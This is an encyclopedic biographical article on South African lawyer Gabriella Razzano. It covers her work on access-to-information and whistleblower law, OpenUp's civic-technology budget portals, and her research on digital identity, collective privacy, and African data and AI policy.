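# Gabriella Razzano: her work on access to information, civic technology and data governance in South Africa

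## Legal training and work at the Open Democracy Advice Centre

Gabriella Razzano is a South African lawyer and researcher who works on access to information, the effects of digital systems on people who depend on the state, and data governance (the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and benefit from data). She is co-founder and executive director of OpenUp, a Cape Town organisation that builds civic technology, software and data tools that help people deal with government and hold it to account. She began her career in law, clerking at the Constitutional Court, and in September 2011 joined the Open Democracy Advice Centre (ODAC), a law centre for access to information and whistleblower protection. While at ODAC she helped to found Code for South Africa, the forerunner of OpenUp. She later researched data policy at Research ICT Africa before taking charge of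 OpenUp.

### The laws she worked with

Section 32 of the South African constitution gives everyone the right to access any information the state holds. It also covers privately held information that a person needs to exercise or protect a right. In one case that ODAC joined as a friend of the court, a widow asked a private hospital for its internal report on nursing standards after her husband died there. The courts refused her request, which shows that a case can depend on what counts as needing the information.

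Parliament gave effect to the right through the Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA). *Pounding Pavements, Knocking on Doors*, a campaign history edited by Edetaen Ojo, describes it as the first national law of its kind in Africa. A requester applies to the information officer of the body concerned, who has 30 days to answer and may refuse only on grounds listed in the Act, such as another person's privacy or national defence. Even when one of these grounds applies, the officer must release a record that would reveal a serious breach of the law, or an imminent danger to public safety or the environment, if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm.

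PAIA is of little use to people who do not know that a record exists. The Protected Disclosures Act 26 of 2000 is meant for insiders, who do know. It forbids employers to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing in good faith. Such punishment, termed "occupational detriment" in the Act, ranges from dismissal to a bad reference. Employees qualify for protection more easily if they report to a lawyer, their employer or a watchdog such as the Public Protector. If they report more widely, for instance to a newspaper, they must meet a further condition, such as having reason to fear retaliation or having already reported the matter without result.

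The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA) sets the conditions under which public and private bodies may collect, use and share data about people. It created the Information Regulator, which also enforces PAIA.

### From the Constitutional Court to ODAC

Razzano earned a BA and an LLB at the University of Cape Town, with a distinction in sociology, and then clerked for Justice Yacoob of the Constitutional Court, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Gabriella Razzano*. Her published profiles give no dates for the degrees or the clerkship. In an interview with Valencia Talane for Corruption Watch, a South African anti-corruption organisation, she said that after the human rights work at the court she could not see herself in a commercial practice. She wanted to work for justice for everyone "rather than a select wealthy few". She took a job on PAIA at a small NGO,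 which she does not name, but found it too narrow because transparency involves so much of government that working on a single statute made little sense to her. Through that job she had come across ODAC, which worked more broadly, and she joined it as head of legal research.

The interview is undated, but it took place in mid-2014 at the earliest, because Razzano praises the latest bill to amend the Protected Disclosures Act. The justice department's *Invitation for Public Comments on the Draft Protected Disclosures Amendment Bill* (2014) set a deadline of 4 July 2014 for comments on the first draft. Razzano also mentions a talk to UNESCO in Tunisia in 2012 and another in Paris "this year", and refers to her place on the *Mail & Guardian* newspaper's 2013 list of 200 young South Africans as a past event. The interview could also date from 2015, when a further version of the bill was circulating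 and African campaigners were still travelling to UNESCO in Paris.

Asked whether South Africa's government was generally corrupt, Razzano spoke of "an embedded culture of corruption". She argued that few people have access to wealth, so many come to see public service as a way to get it. In her view, corruption in large state contracts is so common that a bribe of R500 seems trivial to the official who takes it. She thought that many officials were trying to change this, inside structures "almost too damaged, and designed to hold secrets". She offers no figures for these opinions, but they explain her priorities, because if institutions keep secrets, a right to request documents will achieve little without people inside who are willing to talk.

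ODAC had already been involved in litigation when Razzano arrived. Alison Tilley, its director from 2001 to 2013, lists *Brümmer v Minister of Social Development* among its cases. In that case, the Constitutional Court in 2009 struck down a 30-day limit for challenging a PAIA refusal in court. Razzano worked more on research, submissions to Parliament and regional standards.

### The Model Law on Access to Information for Africa

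The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's human rights charter, adopted a model access to information law in February 2013 and launched it that April. The model law is not binding, and in the preface to the *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa* (2013), the Commission describes it as a tool that states may adopt whole, in part or with changes. Only 11 of the African Union's 54 members had access laws at the time, and many of those laws followed foreign examples that took no account of poor record-keeping, official secrecy, illiteracy or the cost of going to court.

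The text addresses those problems fairly directly. Public bodies, and private bodies within its scope, must create and organise records, since people cannot obtain records that nobody kept. They must also publish some information without waiting for a request, appoint information officers and help people frame requests. If a body does not reply in time, the law treats its silence as a refusal, so the requester can seek a review. The exemptions for matters such as national security, privacy and commercial confidentiality are subject to a public-interest override. After internal review, requesters can turn to an independent oversight body, whose information commissioners can hear complaints, audit compliance and issue orders. The courts are the last resort. PAIA had no such oversight body at the time, so South Africans whose internal appeals failed had to litigate.

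The drafting took about two and a half years. The Commission authorised it in November 2010 and put its special rapporteur on freedom of expression, Pansy Tlakula, in charge. The University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights coordinated the work. Ten experts prepared a first draft by April 2011. Consultations in Mozambique, Kenya, Senegal and Tunisia followed, along with a public call for comments.

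Razzano's part in this is less clear. Taryn Mackay's *Mail & Guardian* entry, *Gabriella Razzano*, describes her as a member of "the original drafting team". Frans Viljoen, director of the Centre for Human Rights, did not mention her when he thanked nine members of the working group by name at the launch, in a speech printed in the Centre's *Official launch of the Model Law on Access to Information in Africa* (2013). This omission does not rule out her involvement, because the Centre counted ten members in the group and Viljoen credited the writing to a smaller drafting group whose members he did not list.

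The first draft was ready five months before Razzano joined ODAC, so if she was on the original drafting team, it must have been during her earlier PAIA job. In *Model access to information law for Africa* (2011), the South African History Archive, an NGO with a freedom of information programme, reported that its staff sat on the drafting team but did not name them. The archive fits Razzano's description of her first employer, but identifying it as that employer is a guess. The more modest wording in her own profile at The Conversation, that she "contributed to the drafting", is the version to rely on.

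The Model Law's influence is also debatable. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2011), commenting on the draft, doubted that many states would adopt it as such and expected it mainly to raise awareness and supply drafting ideas. By 2021, according to Ojo's history, 25 African countries had access laws. The publisher's description of *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa and other regional instruments*, a collection of conference papers, credits the Model Law with significant influence. But the Centre for Human Rights, which organised that conference, had also coordinated the drafting of the Model Law. Several states also had bills under way before 2013, so the Model Law cannot account for the whole rise from 11 to 25.

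### Amending the Protected Disclosures Act

The second case is much better documented. Razzano told Talane that she had addressed Parliament in person on several bills and had seen some of ODAC's suggestions "directly incorporated" into the whistleblower bill, but she did not say which. Part of the answer is in ODAC's submission to Parliament of 18 August 2016, *Protected Disclosures Amendment Bill*. Eight of its twelve footnotes cite two reports by Razzano, *Empowering Our Whistleblowers* (2014) and *Heroes Under Fire* (2015). The submission matches three features of the bill to positions in the 2014 report: a duty to respond to disclosures within a fixed time, fuller compensation, and immunity for people who break confidentiality rules to expose wrongdoing. This supports her claim, but credit is hard to divide because the South African Law Reform Commission, a state body, had already recommended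 the immunity in 2007.

The submission also asked for changes, and these can be set against the text in the Government Gazette's *Protected Disclosures Amendment Act, 2017* (2017).

| ODAC's request, August 2016 | The Act of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Scrap the extra time for deciding whether to investigate, or cap it at about three months | Up to six months, with notice to the worker at least every two months |
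| Give the whistleblower the outcome in writing | A duty to report the outcome, with no mention of writing |
| Protect workers whose employer never told them about its reporting procedure | New wording to much the same effect |
| Let more bodies receive disclosures, including the human rights, gender, cultural and electoral commissions | Adds the first three, and the Public Service Commission |
| Protect the whistleblower's identity | No general duty |
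| Allow a financial reward, on the model of an environmental law that offers up to a quarter of the fine | No reward |

The Act also extended protection to contractors, consultants and agency workers, which ODAC had welcomed in the bill.

ODAC got about half of what it wanted on immunity. The bill's immunity covered only people who revealed a criminal offence, and ODAC proposed using PAIA's public-interest test, which also covers serious breaches of the law and dangers to the public. Corruption Watch objected to the same restriction because it would leave out irregular state purchasing. Parliament added substantial breaches of the law but no separate ground for public danger. It also wrote that a court "may" find the whistleblower free of liability, where ODAC's draft had said "shall", so people deciding whether to speak cannot be sure in advance that the immunity will apply.

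The most disputed provision created a new crime of disclosing false information, with up to two years in prison. ODAC wanted it removed, arguing that false information could not count as a protected disclosure anyway and that the law already had remedies for defamation and fraud. The provision also covered people who "ought reasonably to have known" that their information was false, which might deter an employee with incomplete evidence. In GroundUp's *New law makes whistle-blowing riskier*, Tilley, by then ODAC's advocacy manager, described the arguments for the provision. Supporters in the parliamentary committee spoke of ruined reputations, and one member noted that suing a poor accuser for defamation gains the victim nothing. Tilley replied that there was no evidence of unusual numbers of malicious reports in South Africa, but there was evidence that people kept quiet for fear of losing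 their jobs.

Parliament kept the crime but narrowed it. A prosecutor must now prove an intention to cause harm and actual harm, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must authorise the case in writing. An honest employee who gets the facts wrong should therefore be safe from conviction. The threat of a charge may still deter people, as the law article *Section 9b of the protected disclosures amendment act 5 of 2017* (2018) argues, but neither its argument nor Tilley's measures that effect.

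After the 2017 reform, pressure for stronger whistleblower protection continued. In August 2021 gunmen killed Babita Deokaran, a Gauteng health department official who had exposed corruption. In 2022 the Zondo Commission, the judicial inquiry into the capture of state institutions by private interests, called for stronger whistleblower law. The Legal Resources Centre (2026) lists the commission's complaints about the existing Act, including unclear procedures, weak physical protection, no rewards and no cover outside employment. Razzano had already identified the lack of cover outside employment in her 2014 report.

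In April 2026 the government published a draft Protected Disclosures Bill. The justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, said in *Release of Protected Disclosures Bill for Public Comment* that revealing a whistleblower's identity without consent would generally be a crime, and that whistleblowers could receive financial awards in some cases. ODAC had asked for confidentiality and rewards ten years earlier and got neither. The draft also provides for witness protection and legal aid, makes employers prove that any action they took was unconnected with the disclosure, and cuts the time for deciding on a disclosure to ten days. Public comment closed in May, but the bill still had to go to Parliament. In September Lalelisile Mncwabe wrote in *South Africa* (2026), an opinion piece carried by allAfrica, that little had changed; the courts had convicted Deokaran's killers, but whoever ordered the murder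 remained free.

### The African Platform and ODAC's last years

Alongside the parliamentary work, Razzano chaired the working group of the African Platform on Access to Information for three years, by her own account. The group, a coalition of nine organisations including ODAC, began to form in 2009. It organised the Cape Town conference that led to the platform's declaration of September 2011, and became known by the platform's name only afterwards. It wanted African states to pass access laws and the United Nations to recognise 28 September as a day for the right to information. The group's *Statement* (2014) records that Edetaen Ojo became chair in March 2014 for one year, succeeding Gilbert Sendugwa, so Razzano's term is very unlikely to have begun before 2015. UNESCO proclaimed the day in November 2015, and the UN General Assembly did so in October 2019. Ojo's history acknowledges Razzano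 among many contributors, but credits the final lobbying in New York to Ojo, Sendugwa and Zoé Titus, a later chair.

She also became ODAC's executive director. Two profiles titled *Gabriella Razzano* list the post, one from WISER, a research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, and the other a conference profile on Sched, but no source gives a date for it. Mukelani Dimba was executive director while Razzano was still head of research, so she held the post after him. Tilley, who worked at ODAC part-time until 2018, writes of what it achieved "in its 17 years". Counted from 2001, those years end in about 2018, so Razzano was probably director in the few years before ODAC closed. None of these accounts gives a reason for the closure.

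## Code for South Africa, OpenUp and her current posts

Code for South Africa, the non-profit that Razzano helped to start while at ODAC, wanted government to publish open data (data that anyone may use and share) before anyone had to request it under PAIA. It also built tools to help people make sense of that data.

The two approaches overlapped in practice. One article in OpenUp's *Latest news*, an index of the organisation's articles up to about 2019, is about a dataset that a partner, the activist group Ndifuna Ukwazi, obtained from the City of Cape Town through a PAIA request. Another describes a small hackathon that Code for South Africa held with ODAC so that participants could explore data about their own neighbourhoods.

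### The founders

Adi Eyal, the first director, trained as a computer scientist and had spent 15 years writing commercial software. In OpenUp's *Innovator Q&A*, he traced the organisation back to the Open Data and Democracy Initiative, which began in 2011 and ran a large hackathon called Coding for Democracy. Many groups took part, but nobody made a career of it and the initiative faded. Code for South Africa followed in October 2013, with a grant from the African News Innovation Challenge to encourage data journalism. An early profile lists Eyal as director, Greg Kempe as principal technologist and Jennifer Walker as head of product and community management.

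Razzano is not on that short staff list. A profile from her time at ODAC, published by the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments commit to openness reforms, describes her as "a Founding Director". Her more recent profiles say "co-founder". The two descriptions are compatible, since one of the first directors can fairly claim to have helped found the organisation, but "founding director" is more exact. Eyal ran the organisation, and *Adi Eyal*, a profile from the International Center for Journalists, calls him "the founder". Whether Kempe or Walker should also count as founders is unclear.

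A profile from the South African Institute of International Affairs lists her as Code for South Africa's director of strategy and policy, as well as giving her ODAC post and her role as chair of the African Platform working group. The profile was probably written between 2015 and 2017, given the likely dates of her term as chair and the organisation's change of name in 2017.

### Why it became OpenUp

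Eyal announced the new name, OpenUp, on 15 March 2017, after spending eight months trying to convince himself that the change was unnecessary. The old name, Code for South Africa, followed those of similar groups abroad, such as Code for America, and gave people the wrong idea of the organisation's work. Eyal (2017) wrote in *Code4SA is now OpenUp* that coding was "simply one of the tools we use to achieve our goals".

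A more serious reason for the change was that Eyal had come to think that technology was only about a tenth of the solution and that transparency by itself was "completely useless". If people learn what is going on but have no way to act on it, he told his interviewer, "You've just ruined their day." He summed up the new aim as "inform, empower, activate". Informing meant open data, and empowering meant making action easier, for example by giving people template letters for taking part in a municipal budget. Activating meant getting people who were able to act to do so, and he admitted that the organisation was still experimenting with this.

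The organisation's founding principles contain much the same argument. OpenUp treats openness as the presumption "across all sectors", including open-source software and open contracting, and bases this on section 32 of the constitution. But it holds that opening data is not enough to realise people's rights, because the data must mean something to them and the technology must start from their needs. It also commits to building up the wider open data community rather than its own capacity to that community's detriment.

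Because section 32 applies to some private records, the principles also cover data held outside government. OpenUp tried to act on this in 2017 with Transparent Corporates, a project on who owns companies, how they deal with the state and how they affect the communities around them. OpenUp's *Opening up corporate data* explains that the public-sector information the organisation had used until then was at least "out there, somewhere". OpenUp's work on companies had ended by about 2019.

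### Money, methods and open code

OpenUp has relied on grants and commissioned work. Besides the founding grant, the programme Making All Voices Count supported a project with Black Sash, a human rights organisation. Eyal thought the project had shown that communities could use data without apps or expensive phones. For consulting clients, OpenUp fixed the budget and let the scope vary. Its staff worked in two-week stretches, tried things cheaply and ended each project with a report on what they had learned. Eyal acknowledged that needing to pay salaries had drawbacks. He said the group had been "shooting in all directions" in its early years, and he advised newcomers to focus on a single issue, even if that made funding harder to find at first.

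OpenUp publishes much of the resulting software on the code-sharing site GitHub, including the code for its municipal finance site and for Wazimap, a program for exploring census data on maps and charts. GitHub users have made 32 copies of the Wazimap code to work on themselves, which suggests some reuse, though a copy may not lead to a working site.

OpenUp's other long-running work is training. During a fellowship with the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), Eyal led the creation of what ICFJ describes as Africa's first data journalism academy and newsroom. OpenUp later ran short courses in Johannesburg and Durban on finding, cleaning and presenting data. The training fits its early decision to focus on demand for data. Eyal doubted that South Africa had enough people able to read data, even if government published all of it.

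### Municipal Money and Vulekamali

Two public budget sites put these ideas to the test, and the National Treasury, South Africa's finance ministry, was a partner in both.

Municipal Money went live in October 2016, after the finance minister promised a municipal data portal in that year's budget speech. The Treasury consulted civil society groups in three cities and developed the site with Code for South Africa. According to National Treasury's *Treasury launches open local government financial data portal*, it was the first free, user-friendly source of financial information on every municipality in the country.

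Municipalities submit the figures to the Treasury, which has collected such data since the 2003/4 financial year. The site presents them as charts, maps and short videos, with explanations for people who know nothing about public finance. Residents can look up a municipality's grants, its balance sheet, and its spending on new assets, repairs and maintenance, and compare the municipality with others. The launch version also let residents email municipal managers from the page. Analysts and programmers can download the raw data or connect their own software to it, and they may reuse it for free, even commercially.

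The Treasury's launch statement called the information "verified", but the terms of use on the National Treasury data site warn that the datasets may have limitations and ask users to report inconsistencies. Figures from different years may also not be comparable, because municipalities change. In 2016 alone, the country created 29 and abolished 40. The Treasury describes the site as politically neutral. It is meant to help people see where money goes and whether spending falls within accepted norms, and any criticism of a council's spending has to come from the reader.

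Vulekamali does a similar job for national and provincial government. It is a project of the Treasury and Imali Yethu, a coalition of civil society organisations. OpenUp's *The South African National and Provincial Budgets* describes OpenUp as the "appointed service provider". A member of the public suggested the name, which loosely means "open money", in a competition. The site went live in February 2018, just before that year's budget.

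Vulekamali was meant mainly to get people to use budget data that was already public. South Africa had just tied with New Zealand for first place among 115 countries in the 2017 Open Budget Index, an international ranking of budget transparency. But Mzekandaba (2018), in *Budget data becomes user-friendly*, reported that the Treasury had noticed people made less use of its published data than they could. On Vulekamali, users can pick a department and a year and see budgeted and actual spending, broken down by programme and subprogramme. The site also explains the budget process and what happens at each time of year. Open Government Partnership's *Fiscal Openness* adds that the project held "Civic Information Drives" to teach people how to use the site.

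The Treasury has continued to add to the site. In its open government plan for June 2024 to June 2026, South Africa promised more financial data on municipalities and on public entities that are partly or wholly autonomous. Open Government Partnership's *South Africa Action Plan Review 2024–2026* (2025) judged this commitment's potential to be modest. By August 2026, Vulekamali's menu had a section on public entities marked "New", so the Treasury had acted on at least part of the promise.

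### Whether the portals changed anything

There is little evidence that ordinary residents use these sites. South Africa's 2020–2022 open government plan promised budget transparency that would reach marginalised communities. The independent review in Open Government Partnership's *Transformative Fiscal Transparency* found both portals up to date and easy to use, but no evidence that marginalised communities at the local level had got information from them. The reviewers could not verify whether the data had increased participation or accountability. They did not conclude that the commitment had failed, and they had little to measure progress against because the government had set no milestones for it.

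Open Cities Lab, another civic technology group, is more pointed in *When Open Data Misses the Streetlight*. It accepts that the portals are valuable to researchers and journalists, but argues that for many residents and municipal officials all this data is "still not helping to fix the broken streetlight". This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it is plausible, since a total for repairs and maintenance can show that a municipality spends too little without showing residents when a streetlight will be mended.

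The law requires pharmaceutical companies to submit their prices to the health department every year. OpenUp's medicine price tool lets a patient compare a branded medicine with its generic equivalents, and the patient can then ask for the cheaper one. Someone who finds a problem on Municipal Money has the far harder task of persuading a municipality to act, and any improvement that followed would be difficult to trace back to the website. OpenUp's staff are aware of this difficulty. mySociety's *Discovering TICTeC 1* discusses a talk that Shaun Russell gave at a conference on the impact of civic technology, titled "Have you empirically improved transparency and accountability?"

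None of these accounts names Razzano as the designer of a tool. Open Data's Impact's *Open Data for Developing Economies Case Studies* calls Eyal the "prime driver" of the medicine price tool. World Summit Award's *OpenUp* (2023), an entry for an international digital prize, comes closest to crediting Razzano, listing her and Lailah Ryklief as producers. But it credits them for OpenUp's whole citizen engagement programme, which includes a searchable collection of government gazettes, a guide to political party funding, a calculator of domestic workers' living costs and Vulekamali. Several parts of the programme predate Razzano's time in charge.

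### Taking over as executive director

Razzano probably became executive director of OpenUp between 2019 and 2022, though the exact date is not public. Eyal was still director in March 2017. Razzano's undated profile at The Conversation, apparently written before she took over, describes her as a research fellow at Research ICT Africa and only a "Founding Director" of OpenUp. It also calls her an Atlantic Senior Fellow, a title for people who have completed the Atlantic fellowship, which she began with the 2018 intake. She was executive director by about September 2022, when a speaker profile on Sched for an event linked to that year's UN General Assembly gave her that title.

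Under her, OpenUp has done more to support other organisations across Africa. It has run an incubator for anti-corruption data projects and, with the United Nations Foundation, a training programme for more than 400 people. mySociety's *Six months of African pro-democracy innovating* (2025), the notice for a conference session on this work, places it in the context of shrinking funds for African civic groups. OpenUp also appears to be involved in African Digital Democracy Innovators, a network with its own fund that was active in November 2026. The network keeps its library of funding opportunities and teaching material on OpenUp's pages, although the network's website does not specify the relationship.

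### Fellowships and other posts

Razzano's best-documented fellowship is the Atlantic Fellowship for Social and Economic Equity, a London School of Economics programme for people working on inequality, which also funded a report she wrote. Some of her profiles call the same fellowship one on "Social and Income Inequality". In a statement for the Atlantic Fellows programme, she argued that debates about equality online had stopped too early, at whether everyone could get a connection. She said existing inequalities also affect "who speaks, when, and how often", so people with equal access may still not be able to take part equally. Her argument is close to Eyal's complaint about transparency, since both concern people being given something they may not be in a position to use.

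By the time she was ODAC's head of research, she had taken part as a "Global Digital Leader" in the US State Department's International Visitor Leadership Program, which brings professionals to the United States for short visits. She has also been an Internet Governance Fellow, but her profiles do not name the body that awarded the fellowship.

As of late 2026, Razzano leads OpenUp and holds two other roles. One is a doctoral fellowship in the Trust Programme at the University of the Witwatersrand's WISER institute, according to a conference profile from Civic Tech Africa. The profile does not give the subject of her doctorate.

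Her WISER profile also lists her as an adviser to the "African AI Observatory", without identifying who runs it or describing her role. The likeliest match is the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance with Canadian and British public funding, but the similar name is the only evidence. That observatory studies how AI affects Africans, collects examples of its use and trains people to govern it. The center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes one of the observatory's studies, which used 3,095 interviews from a national survey and found that about two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means.

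## Research on privacy, identity systems and data policy

At Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank on digital policy, Razzano mostly studied the information people give to the state, whereas her earlier work at ODAC had involved trying to get information from it. Her Atlantic Fellows profile lists her as a Senior Research Fellow at the think tank, working on data governance, the regulation of digital economies in southern Africa, and digital identity and privacy.

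No source gives the date of her appointment, but she was writing for the institute by February 2020. Africa Portal lists four pieces she wrote for it between October 2020 and October 2021. She probably left in late 2021 or in 2022, since she was running OpenUp by about September 2022.

### Identity systems

Development agencies were then promoting universal biometric identity systems, which recognise people by their fingerprints or faces, partly to bring poor Africans into banking. Banks must check their customers' identities, and a universal ID would make that easier. In *'Good ID' and Financial Inclusion*, Razzano (2020) objected that such systems can do three different jobs: establish who someone is, confirm that the person authorises a transaction, and classify the person, for instance as eligible for a grant. Each job needs different data, and a single system for all of them would collect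 everything first and "ask questions of it later".

She thought dropping the requirement for a physical address would be a better first step. She also pointed to distance from services as a cause of exclusion. In the institute's survey, 71% of Africans had no access to formal financial services, rising to 81% in rural areas. That gap is consistent with her explanation, but other rural disadvantages, such as lower incomes, could also contribute to it.

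Razzano (2021), in *AI4D*, studied BACE-API, Ghanaian facial recognition software trained to identify African faces. She doubted that it would do much for financial inclusion, because recognising a face does not remove the structural reasons why people lack accounts. The secrecy of private companies also made it hard to identify particular harms. She recommended socio-economic risk assessments before and after such systems go into use.

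She also wrote the South African study for a ten-country project on digital identity, which the institute ran with the Centre for Internet and Society in Delhi. South Africa's Identification Act dates from 1997, long before POPIA, the country's data protection law. Razzano (2021), in *Digital Identity in South Africa*, called the resulting protection patchy and warned that a new identity policy might not manage the risks unless POPIA was fully in force across government and business.

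### The privacy paradox

Razzano makes her main argument about consent in a short concept note, *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights*. The note is dated February 2020, but Research ICT Africa's suggested citation gives 2021, which must be right because the note cites an article Razzano published in November 2020.

Razzano's note is about the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy yet give their data away for small rewards such as access to social media. Researchers have argued either that people value privacy less than they claim, or that they value it but act against their own wishes. Razzano begins with the American legal scholar Daniel Solove, who denies that there is a paradox. He argues that handing over one piece of data does not reveal a person's general attitude to privacy, and that many protections remain in place after the exchange. Solove blames "privacy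 self-management", the practice of leaving individuals to protect themselves.

Razzano adds that both explanations assume a real choice. Giving up data suggests that people place little value on privacy or are acting irrationally only if they could have kept the data and managed without what was offered in return. In 2018 about 45% of South African households depended on social grants, and the state had been collecting biometric data to distribute them for more than two decades. Applicants who refuse to provide data may lose income they need to live on, so agreeing to provide it is very weak evidence of how much they value privacy.

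Razzano does not think the state should stop collecting the data. Lack of identity documents has historically been one of the largest barriers to getting a grant, and apartheid excluded most South Africans from much of what the state provided. Someone who readily gives a fingerprint may be responding sensibly to a history of being invisible to the government.

Razzano thinks better consent procedures would not solve the problem. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, she argues that a right is of limited use to people who lack the means to exercise it. Grant applicants can learn from a clearer form what will happen to their data, but they still need the grant too much to refuse.

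Finally, Razzano argues that one person's data can expose other members of the same group, whereas individual consent treats the risk as belonging only to the person who gives the data. An identity database also lets a government or company classify and control whole groups. Her example is refugees, whom registration can endanger. She quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares privacy to clean air and safe drinking water, which millions of individual choices cannot secure. Razzano therefore wants data protection authorities that people can turn to and collective arrangements such as data trusts.

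The argument about choice is convincing, at least for grants, but it supports strict limits on the state just as well as it supports collective rights. The case for collective rights depends on harm to groups, yet the note gives no South African example of one person's data harming others. It also does not explain who would act for a group or what would happen when its members disagreed.

### The case for individual rights

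Besides relying on consent, data protection law typically limits what an organisation may collect, ties the data to a stated purpose, and requires accuracy and security. These duties can protect a grant recipient who had no real chance to refuse consent. Individual rights also let one person complain without waiting for a group to organise, and can protect that person from the group's own leaders.

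Individual rights can also serve groups. Razzano's note cites lawsuits against national identity schemes in Mauritius and Kenya. The first petitioner in the Kenyan case was the Nubian Rights Forum, an organisation for a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers.

Consent may also be worth trying again. Global Voices' *Digital ID systems in Africa* (2025) treats the lack of informed consent as a central problem and cites research that found African governments mostly built their biometric databases before they had solid data protection rules. On this account, consent failed partly because governments never gave people the information they needed. People who know what an agency is doing with their data can at least challenge misuse later, even if they could not refuse at the start.

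Razzano could accept most of this. She objects to self-management as the "sole (or chief) model", and in her South African study she calls for POPIA to be fully implemented. The remaining dispute is whether legal duties and individual complaints are enough.

Later research supports her on the lack of choice. A report from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain examined ten more African countries, using the same evaluation framework as the 2021 project. It found that governments were imposing digital ID and that millions could not get essential services as a result, according to Biometric Update's *African digital ID systems need better governance by stronger independent bodies*. But the researchers' account in Polity's *Biometric IDs are being rolled out in Africa* (2026) also describes people who cannot register because of disability, illiteracy or the cost of a phone and data.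 A better consent form or a data trust would do little for these people, who need a way to get services without the digital system.

Razzano also bases collective privacy on ubuntu, the African idea that people are human through other people. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights contains no right to privacy, reportedly because its drafters thought such a right too individualistic. She responds that ubuntu adapts privacy rather than excluding it. CIPIT's *The Muddle that is Africa and Privacy*, from a Kenyan university research centre, also rejects the idea that Africans do not value privacy, but it stresses that ubuntu's concept of human dignity overlaps with the one behind European privacy law. Ubuntu can therefore support both individual and collective rights, but it does not settle how to balance them.

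### The African Union Data Policy Framework

In 2021 the African Union Commission hired Research ICT Africa to help a task team draft a data policy for the continent, with German development funding. The AU's Executive Council endorsed the resulting framework in February 2022. The framework does not legally bind member states, according to CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief*.

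The framework, published by the African Union (2022), tries to make data useful to African economies while protecting the people it describes. It asks states to:

- pass data protection laws and maintain independent, properly funded authorities to enforce them;
- let data move between African countries, with safeguards for human rights and security;
- set open data standards and share more public data with researchers and businesses;
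- let people take their data from one service to another, so that gig workers, for example, can change platforms;
- build digital identity, payment and cloud systems that work across borders;
- coordinate the regulators responsible for data, competition and particular industries;
- ratify the AU's convention on cyber security and personal data protection.

Razzano's contribution to the African Union Data Policy Framework is unclear. Her WISER profile says she helped draft it, which is plausible because she was publishing with Research ICT Africa that year. But the framework's acknowledgements name dozens of people from other bodies and credit Research ICT Africa only as an organisation. The institute's project page, *African Union Data Policy Framework*, names nobody. The Internet Governance Forum's page *Alison Gillwald* identifies Gillwald, the institute's executive director, as leader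 of the team.

Her influence is not obvious in the text. Its support for open data and strong data protection authorities matches her views, but many people in the field share them. The main recommendations do not include a collective privacy right, and they treat digital identity largely as infrastructure for trade and services.

Putting the framework into practice has been slow. Research ICT Africa's *AU regional economic community capacity building on Data Policy Framework* (2023) describes a two-year training programme that the institute began in July 2023, starting with the regional blocs for east, west and southern Africa. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* reports that at a later forum the institute's Priya Chetty still listed fragmented laws and weak enforcement among the obstacles.

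According to her profiles, Razzano also contributed to the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, a 2014 civil society statement on how human rights apply online. The profiles do not specify which parts she worked on.

### Learning from existing law

By 2023 several African governments were writing AI strategies. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) warned them against treating AI as so exceptional that it needed entirely new rules and institutions. That approach could lead governments to duplicate work, rely even more on consultants, and overlook existing laws.

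Razzano, by then at OpenUp, is the last of the six authors. The paper credits her with helping to write the original draft, but not with designing the work or collecting material. A Canadian grant to Research ICT Africa for the African Observatory on Responsible AI funded the paper, which makes it more likely that this observatory is the "African AI Observatory" she advises.

The team reviewed public policies, laws and government websites in 12 countries: Benin, Botswana, Egypt, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They used UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics to decide what to look for, searched the documents for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence, and then read the relevant passages closely. Most of the material dated from 2018 to 2023. They found rules in several unrelated fields that governments could adapt.

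| Existing rule or practice | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|
| Botswana's 2014 electronic transactions law makes the party behind an automated system accountable for its messages, unless the system failed to run as programmed | Deciding who is liable |
| Zambia's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automatic processing and lets people ask for human intervention | Human review |
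| South Africa's air pollution rules specify approved computer models and require enough information for officials to judge the results | Checking AI models |
| A digital project in Malawi publishes its bids and contract awards and accepts public complaints | Buying AI systems |
| Namibia's conservancy committees help communities benefit from local natural resources and know their rights | Community control of data |

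The Namibian example comes closest to the collective protection in Razzano's concept note, because it involves an identifiable community with a committee to act for it. This arrangement would be harder to copy for 17 million grant recipients scattered across a country. According to the paper, African governments still need to work out how to balance individual and collective rights over AI.

It also finds that many data protection laws restrict automated decisions only where they use personal data, a gap that Razzano and her Research ICT Africa colleagues had described in a 2020 paper for southern African parliamentarians. It adds that access to information laws could help people find out what data was used to make a decision, but that governments often implement these laws poorly.

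The study recommends that governments compare experience across countries and industries and strengthen their basic ability to govern data before deciding whether they need separate AI laws. This is sensible advice, but the study cannot show that the existing rules work, because it left out court decisions and evidence of implementation. It also covered mostly countries in southern and eastern Africa.

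### African AI policy since 2024

African governments have continued to write AI strategies. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in July 2024, and in 2025 almost every member state signed an African declaration on AI backing a scientific panel for the continent. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) counted close to a dozen countries with national strategies or policies, but found only two, Ethiopia and Morocco, with proposed AI laws. Ethiopia's draft largely follows the European Union's approach, banning some uses of AI and regulating others according to their risk. Morocco's would create a regulator.

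Yilma and Wodajo argue that the African Union wrote its strategy mainly to present a common African position in negotiations at the United Nations, and did most of the work in a few months. They think Africa will settle for less than other regions unless stronger rules follow. Plantinga and colleagues would be less worried by the shortage of AI laws itself but, like Yilma and Wodajo, they warn against copying foreign models that do not fit local conditions.

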